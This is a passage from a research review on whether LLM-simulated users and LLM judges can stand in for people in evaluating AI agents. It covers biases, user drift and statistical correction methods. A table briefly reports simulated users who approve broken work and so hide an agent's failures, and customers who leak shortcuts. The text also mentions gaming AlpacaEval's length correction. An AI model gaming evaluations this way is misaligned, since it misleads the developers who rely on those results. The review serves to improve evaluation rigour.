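After the correction for length, Snorkel's model went from about 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to about 10 points behind. Yet the original leaderboard had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. The correction raised this to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The original AlpacaEval was therefore right about the broad order but unreliable for closer rivals, particularly when one wrote much more than the other.

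AlpacaEval is one such case, although its website warned that its judges might favour long answers. The correction for answer length also has limits. A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* treats that information as a separate part of the win rate. Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting most of a chatbot's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones intact. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. An extra safeguard reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

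### Survey respondents who are right on average

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to simulate survey respondents and concluded that its answers to closed-ended questions closely mirrored people's. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with ChatGPT by comparing its answers with those in the American National Election Study, in which people rate how warmly they feel towards various groups.

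Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but that is a lenient test. If people's ratings average 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 25, any simulated average from 35 to 85 would pass. Simulated answers to some questions also varied much less than people's, and the relationships between respondents' characteristics and their answers often differed from those in the real survey.

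Errors in the differences between groups can matter more than errors in the average. Suppose a party's supporters give it 80 points, its opponents give it 20, and the two groups are the same size. If simulated supporters gave it 60 and simulated opponents gave it 40, the average would still be 50, but a researcher studying political division would find a gap of 20 points instead of 60. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, simulated answers about Donald Trump's approval rating were off by about 4 percentage points overall, but by more than 10 within subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

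*Synthetic Data for Social Science* (Eckman, 2025) presents Bisbee and colleagues' finding as a challenge to Argyle and colleagues' claim. The finding is a reason not to extend that claim to other models and questions, but it doesn't overturn the original result, because Bisbee and colleagues tested a different model. Bisbee and colleagues also weren't misled by the matching averages, because they found the problem in the same study. The case is therefore not one in which a simulator passed its checks and still misled.

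### Experiments that change the simulated user

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulated experiments are less controlled than they look. They look better controlled than experiments with real people because a developer can give two agents exactly the same simulated user.

Suppose a developer tells a language model to play a 30-year-old man and has it talk to two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who keeps it general. In the model's training text, people who have technical conversations about exercise are more likely to be serious athletes. The model may therefore play an athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other, even though a real man's athletic history wouldn't depend on which coach he was assigned. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*.

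In a simulated experiment, the average response to treatment *a* is

Σ P(x | a) × R(a, x),

where *x* is a kind of user and R(a, x) is the average response of such users to the treatment. In a randomised experiment with people, the mix of users doesn't depend on the treatment, so P(x) replaces P(x | a).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of athletes and 80% of less active men would be satisfied with either coach, so the choice of coach makes no difference. If the model plays an athlete 75% of the time with the technical coach, the satisfaction rate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%. If it plays one 25% of the time with the general coach, the rate is 70%. The developer would see a 20-point advantage for the general coach that doesn't exist. Drift in the opposite direction could hide a real advantage.

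To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the treatment shouldn't affect, such as race or citizenship. They ask in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence the main result. They then calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of simulated users giving each answer under the two treatments. If 70% say they support a party after one treatment and 50% do after the other, and the rest say they don't, the distance is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Even without drift, chance will usually keep the distance slightly above zero.

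Lin and colleagues looked for drift in a survey with leading statements, and in conversations with agents instructed to praise or criticise a book or film. They found it in most of the models they tested. Two small, older models showed very little drift in the film conversations, perhaps because they were worse at inferring what sort of person would be having the conversation. If so, drift could be worse in better models.

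To reduce drift, researchers asked the simulated users for more details about themselves, then kept those details the same under both treatments. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds of adding details and then settled. For several models in the survey, specifying general details such as income and education initially increased drift, while details related to the topic tended to reduce it.

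The shifting estimates show that the results depend on unstated details of the user. The study includes no comparison with people, so it can't show which estimate is closest to the truth. Some of the control questions are also debatable. A leading political statement might change how real people describe their own politics. *The Illusion of Intervention* describes a plausible way for an experiment to mislead, but it doesn't document a simulator that passed a check against people and then gave a wrong answer.

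*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines tests of whether an assistant gives in when a user challenges it. The study compared real and simulated users' next messages at the same points in recorded conversations. When the assistant disagreed, the main simulator, a GPT model, changed its rate of pushback far less than people did and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to people.

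A check on the overall rate of pushback could miss a simulator's failure to react when the assistant disagrees. If people push back 30% of the time after the assistant disagrees and 10% of the time otherwise, and the two situations are equally common, a simulator that pushes back 20% of the time in both has the right average. The main simulator also tended to dispute wrong claims, even when that meant correcting the position it was supposed to hold. Instructing it to limit its knowledge restored its reaction to disagreement.

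### Recurring causes

Four causes recur, in the documented cases and in the near misses:

- *Leaked information*: the agent receives help that a real user wouldn't give. In *ARGUS*'s tests, up to 64.7% of an agent's successes involved a simulated customer who broke the intended rules, for example by taking a shortcut to the correct result.
- *Errors correlated with the systems compared*: the simulator's mistakes favour some systems over others, as AlpacaEval's did with chatbots that wrote long answers.
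- *Matching averages only*: the overall figure is right, but the variation, the subgroups or the response to a change is wrong.
- *Use outside the validated range*: the simulator worked on the systems or questions in the original check, but developers then apply it to others.

A single case can have several causes. AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers was tolerable among the systems in its original check, but became more serious when developers entered chatbots that wrote much longer ones. The table gives the main cause of each case, including cases from other parts of the research on simulated users.

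| Case | Check it passed | What went wrong | Qualifies? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iEvaLM | Ranked four recommenders as people did | Conversations gave away the wanted film | Yes | Leaked information |
| AlpacaEval | Matched people's majority more often than another person did | Favoured long answers | Yes | Correlated errors |
| ChatGPT as a survey respondent | Averages near people's | Answers varied too little | No, the same study found the fault | Matching averages only |
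| Experiments by Lin and colleagues | None against people | The treatment changed the simulated user | No | Correlated errors |
| Simulated users who push back | None before the study | The main simulator reacted too little to disagreement | No | Matching averages only |
| AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt | Matched people's majority more often than another person did | Didn't reproduce over-optimisation | No, the same study found the fault | Matching averages only |
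| Assistant trained on plain role-playing users | Also improved with unfamiliar simulators | People noticed no improvement | No, the same study found the fault | Correlated errors |
| Simulated users who approve broken work | Raised several validation scores | Hid the agent's failures | No, the fault was deliberate | Matching averages only |
| Automated judge for the Remote Labor Index | Matched people's acceptance rate on four earlier models | Accepted over twice as much of two newer models' work as people did | No, people still did the official judging | Use outside the validated range |
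| τ-bench customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues | None against people | Most made the agent look too successful | No | Never validated |
| τ-bench customers in the study by Seshadri and colleagues | None against people | Success rates were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones | No | Never validated |
| Customers who take shortcuts in *ARGUS* | The agent reached the correct result | The customer had broken the rules | No, the check was of the agent | Leaked information |

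## How much human data does a claim still need?

AlpacaEval's developers checked its judge against crowdworkers, then used it to rank chatbots on the leaderboard that the check hadn't covered. Developers usually treat simulators this way, validating them once and then trusting them. The alternative is to collect some human data for each new claim and use it to correct the simulated result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for simulated participants in behavioural experiments. Most of its argument also applies to simulated users of AI systems.

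### The case for each approach

Validating once is cheaper, and a developer who changes an agent every day can't recruit people for each version. Hullman and colleagues accept validating once for exploratory work, such as deciding what to test next, but they object to treating simulated results as evidence about people on a new question.

That would be safe only under two conditions. The first is that the simulator is as accurate on new tasks as it was on the checked ones, which may be false if the underlying model saw the checked tasks in training. A developer can avoid this problem by listing all the tasks of interest and choosing at random which ones people attempt.

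The second condition, that the simulator's errors must be unrelated to whatever the study compares, is harder to meet. AlpacaEval's judge didn't meet it, because its errors favoured chatbots that wrote long answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

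In a replication of 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A simulator with that tendency would often show a difference between two agents that real users wouldn't notice.

Correcting the result each time avoids both conditions, but people then have to use every agent the developer makes claims about. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a developer with enough human data to estimate the simulator's bias still needs the simulator. The answer depends on how well simulated outcomes predict human ones.

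### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. A developer could use it to estimate an agent's success rate with people as follows:

1. Draw tasks at random from the kind the agent is meant to handle.
2. Have simulated users attempt a large number of them, N, and average the outcomes.
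3. Have both people and simulated users attempt a smaller number of other tasks, n.
4. On those n tasks, subtract each simulated outcome from the human one and average the differences.
5. Add this average difference to the simulated average from step 2.

If Y is the human outcome on a task and f is the simulated one, the variance of the result is

σ²(f) / N + σ²(Y − f) / n,

where σ² is the variance across tasks. The result is correct on average however biased the simulator is, because the bias raises the simulated average and lowers the correction by the same amount.

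Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated conversations. People and simulated users then attempt another 100 tasks:

| | Simulated user succeeds | Simulated user fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 58 | 2 |
| Person fails | 22 | 18 |

The agent succeeds with 60% of people and 80% of simulated users on these tasks, so the correction is −20 points and the estimate is 58%. The human and simulated outcomes differ on 24 of the 100 tasks, so the variance of the differences is 0.24 − 0.20² = 0.20. The variance of the estimate is 0.17/10,000 + 0.20/100, or about 0.002, which gives a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. The 100 people alone would have given an estimate of 60% with a margin of 9.6 points, so adding 10,000 simulated conversations narrowed the margin by 0.8 points.

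If simulated outcomes predict human ones badly, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on N tasks − simulated average on n tasks)

A weight of 0 leaves the simulator out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When N is large, the best weight is roughly the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. In the example, the covariance is 0.58 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.10 and the variance is 0.16, so the best weight is about 0.62. The estimate becomes 58.8%, with a margin of 8.3 points.

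*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 people's answers to correct simulated surveys, and the precision of the results depended heavily on the weight. With a weight of 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than estimates from the human answers alone, equivalent to discarding between 14% and 73% of those answers. With tuned weights, the correction improved precision as much as adding between 1% and 14% more human answers would have.

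Simulated answers alone missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method, and tuned correction using the 100 human answers reduced this to between 3% and 5%. Most of the improvement came from the human answers, which would have been nearly as accurate by themselves because simulation added so little precision.

### How far simulation stretches a human sample

With the best weight and unlimited simulation, n people are worth

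n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes on the same task. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the equivalent rule for planning a study, which is that simulation reduces the number of people required by a fraction ρ².

| Correlation | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
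| 0.9 | 526 |

High correlations are hard to achieve because success on any one task is partly luck. Suppose an agent has exactly the same chance of success on every task with a perfect simulator as with people. If those chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, single human and simulated outcomes have a correlation of only 1/3, so adding the simulator to a test with 100 people gives about the same precision as testing with 113 people. Averaging many simulated runs of each task raises this to 150 at most.

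A good argument for validating a simulator once is that prediction-powered inference starts from scratch each time, so it can't use strong earlier evidence that the simulator has almost no bias.

Unlimited simulation also requires unlimited tasks, because repeating a task doesn't show how the agent would handle a different one. Suppose a developer treats τ-bench's 165 tasks as a sample of what customers might ask, and 100 people each attempt a different task, leaving 65 that only simulated users attempt. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate is then about as precise as one from 111 people without simulation, rather than the 133 that unlimited tasks would give.

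### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to experiments. People provide the reference data, simulated participants provide extra information, and researchers calculate in advance how to split the budget between them. The gains so far are small. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions.

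*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that works out how to divide a budget between human responses and predictions. In its example, a researcher has $5,000, a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best plan is to recruit 970 people, which takes 97% of the budget, and simulate another 7,500, predicting how each would respond to both treatments.

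The plan gives estimates as precise as those from recruiting about 1,900 people, on a budget that would otherwise pay for 1,000. But the data in the example are invented, and the predictions correlate with the answers at about 0.64 and 0.77, far more strongly than in the study of moral dilemmas.

### What a simulator is worth by itself

Some developers will use simulated results without correcting them. A million simulated answers give a very narrow confidence interval, but it may not contain the true value for real people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, therefore limit how many simulated answers a researcher may count.

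Huang and colleagues' method starts with questions that people have already answered. For each one, it builds a deliberately widened interval from k simulated answers and checks whether the interval contains the human average. The researcher increases k until the intervals miss too often, then uses the largest acceptable k for new questions. After an adjustment for the widening, k is roughly the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the simulator's. Huang and colleagues tried eight models on opinion surveys and school maths questions, and found that this number varied substantially between models and subject areas. The method lets researchers validate once and still get a realistic margin of error, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones.

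A rough calculation converts a simulator's bias into an equivalent number of people. The standard error of a success rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a simulator with a bias of b is about as accurate as a sample of p(1 − p)/b² people. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and 77.8% of the most generous simulated customers, a bias of 14.2 points. That simulator estimated the success rate about as accurately as 0.2315/0.142² ≈ 11 people would, however many conversations it had. A simulator with a bias of five points would be about as accurate as 93 people.

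### Why "no significant difference" doesn't validate a simulator

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 50 conversations with people (60%) and 35 of 50 with simulated users (70%). The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.29), but the simulator could still be badly wrong, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to +29 points. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating a non-significant result as evidence of accuracy favours developers who collect less data.

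An *equivalence test* requires the developer to choose the largest acceptable error in advance, such as 5 points, and then show that the difference is smaller. The tolerance ε in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* could serve as this limit. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. One must reject a difference of +5 points or more, and the other must reject a difference of −5 points or less. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. In the example, that interval runs from about −6 to +26, so the simulator fails the test.

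Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of human data. Suppose the true success rate is 60% with both people and simulated users, and the developer runs enough simulations to know the simulated rate almost exactly. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer still needs about 820 human conversations with a 5-point margin, or about 205 with a 10-point margin. If the simulator has some bias, the developer will need more.

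### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two agents takes even more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent conversations for each agent is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' success rates. For rates of 57.5% and 62.5%, this is 7.84 × 0.479 / 0.0025, or about 1,500. The last column below assumes unlimited simulation, the best weight and a correlation of 0.5:

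| Success rates | Human conversations per agent | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% and 62.5% | 1,500 | 1,130 |
| 55% and 65% | 370 | 280 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 70 |

Dou and colleagues paid $11 per conversation. At that rate, detecting the 5-point gap would cost about $33,000, and simulation would save about $8,000 of that. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 human conversations with one agent. With another 495 for a second agent, they could have reliably detected only a gap of about 9 points or more.

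Giving both agents the same tasks helps because neither gets an easier set. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that in machine translation, using different texts for the two systems raised the variance of human comparisons by between 16% and 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

In a paired comparison like this, the saving from simulation depends on a different correlation. The simulator has to predict which tasks people will do better with one agent than with the other. Predicting only which tasks are hard with both agents adds nothing, because the pairing has already removed that variation.

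Gao and colleagues also found that, without correction, 95% confidence intervals based on one language-model judge's scores contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Correction brought this close to 95%. With small human samples, however, the standard corrected test can give false positives, so the researchers recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed result with results obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences.

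### A protocol for validating a simulated user

A developer who wants to make a claim about real users could proceed in this order:

1. State the claim, and the users and tasks it covers, before collecting data. "Agent A succeeds at least five points more often than agent B with American retail customers" determines whom to recruit and how many. "The simulator is realistic" does neither.
2. Keep separate human data for tuning the simulator and for testing it. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing with different users and tasks. When human data are scarce, Krsteski and colleagues recommend spending most of them on correction rather than fine-tuning.
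3. Measure the human ceiling on the same tasks and with the same scoring as for the simulator.
4. Sample both easy and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues defined a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all their simulators, so that luck with one simulator had little effect on the sorting. If the sample contains too many hard tasks, weight the results to match real use.
5. Include several agents. Some should be close in quality, and at least one should be an agent that simulated users ranked low.
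6. Report label-level, behavioural and downstream results separately. Zhou and colleagues recommend separate reporting even alongside a combined index like theirs.
7. Repeat the check when the agent or the simulator changes, even if only the prompt is new. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for a simulated customer to correct the differences from people that they had found. On 50 tasks, its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

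Few developers have the resources to do all this for every agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easier and harder ones. The developer should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same with real people.

This is sensible advice, but Zhou and colleagues don't say how small the set can be. They also had only one agent, so they couldn't test whether a subset would reveal a wrong ranking. With 100 human conversations per agent, the margin of error on the gap between two agents is about 14 points, so a subset of that size could confirm only a lead larger than that.

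The evidence for the other steps is uneven. Separating tuning data from test data is standard statistical practice, and the results from AlpacaFarm and from search show why close rivals matter. It is less clear when to repeat a check. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index began scoring too generously when newer models arrived, but one case isn't enough to establish how much an agent has to change before an old check stops being valid.

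How much human data simulation could save is also uncertain, because the gains reported above come from surveys, moral dilemmas and translation, not conversations with agents. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend a pilot study to measure how well predictions match people's responses before planning the main study. If the correlation is below 0.3, simulation would reduce the number of human conversations needed by less than a tenth, and the developer might as well use the human data alone.
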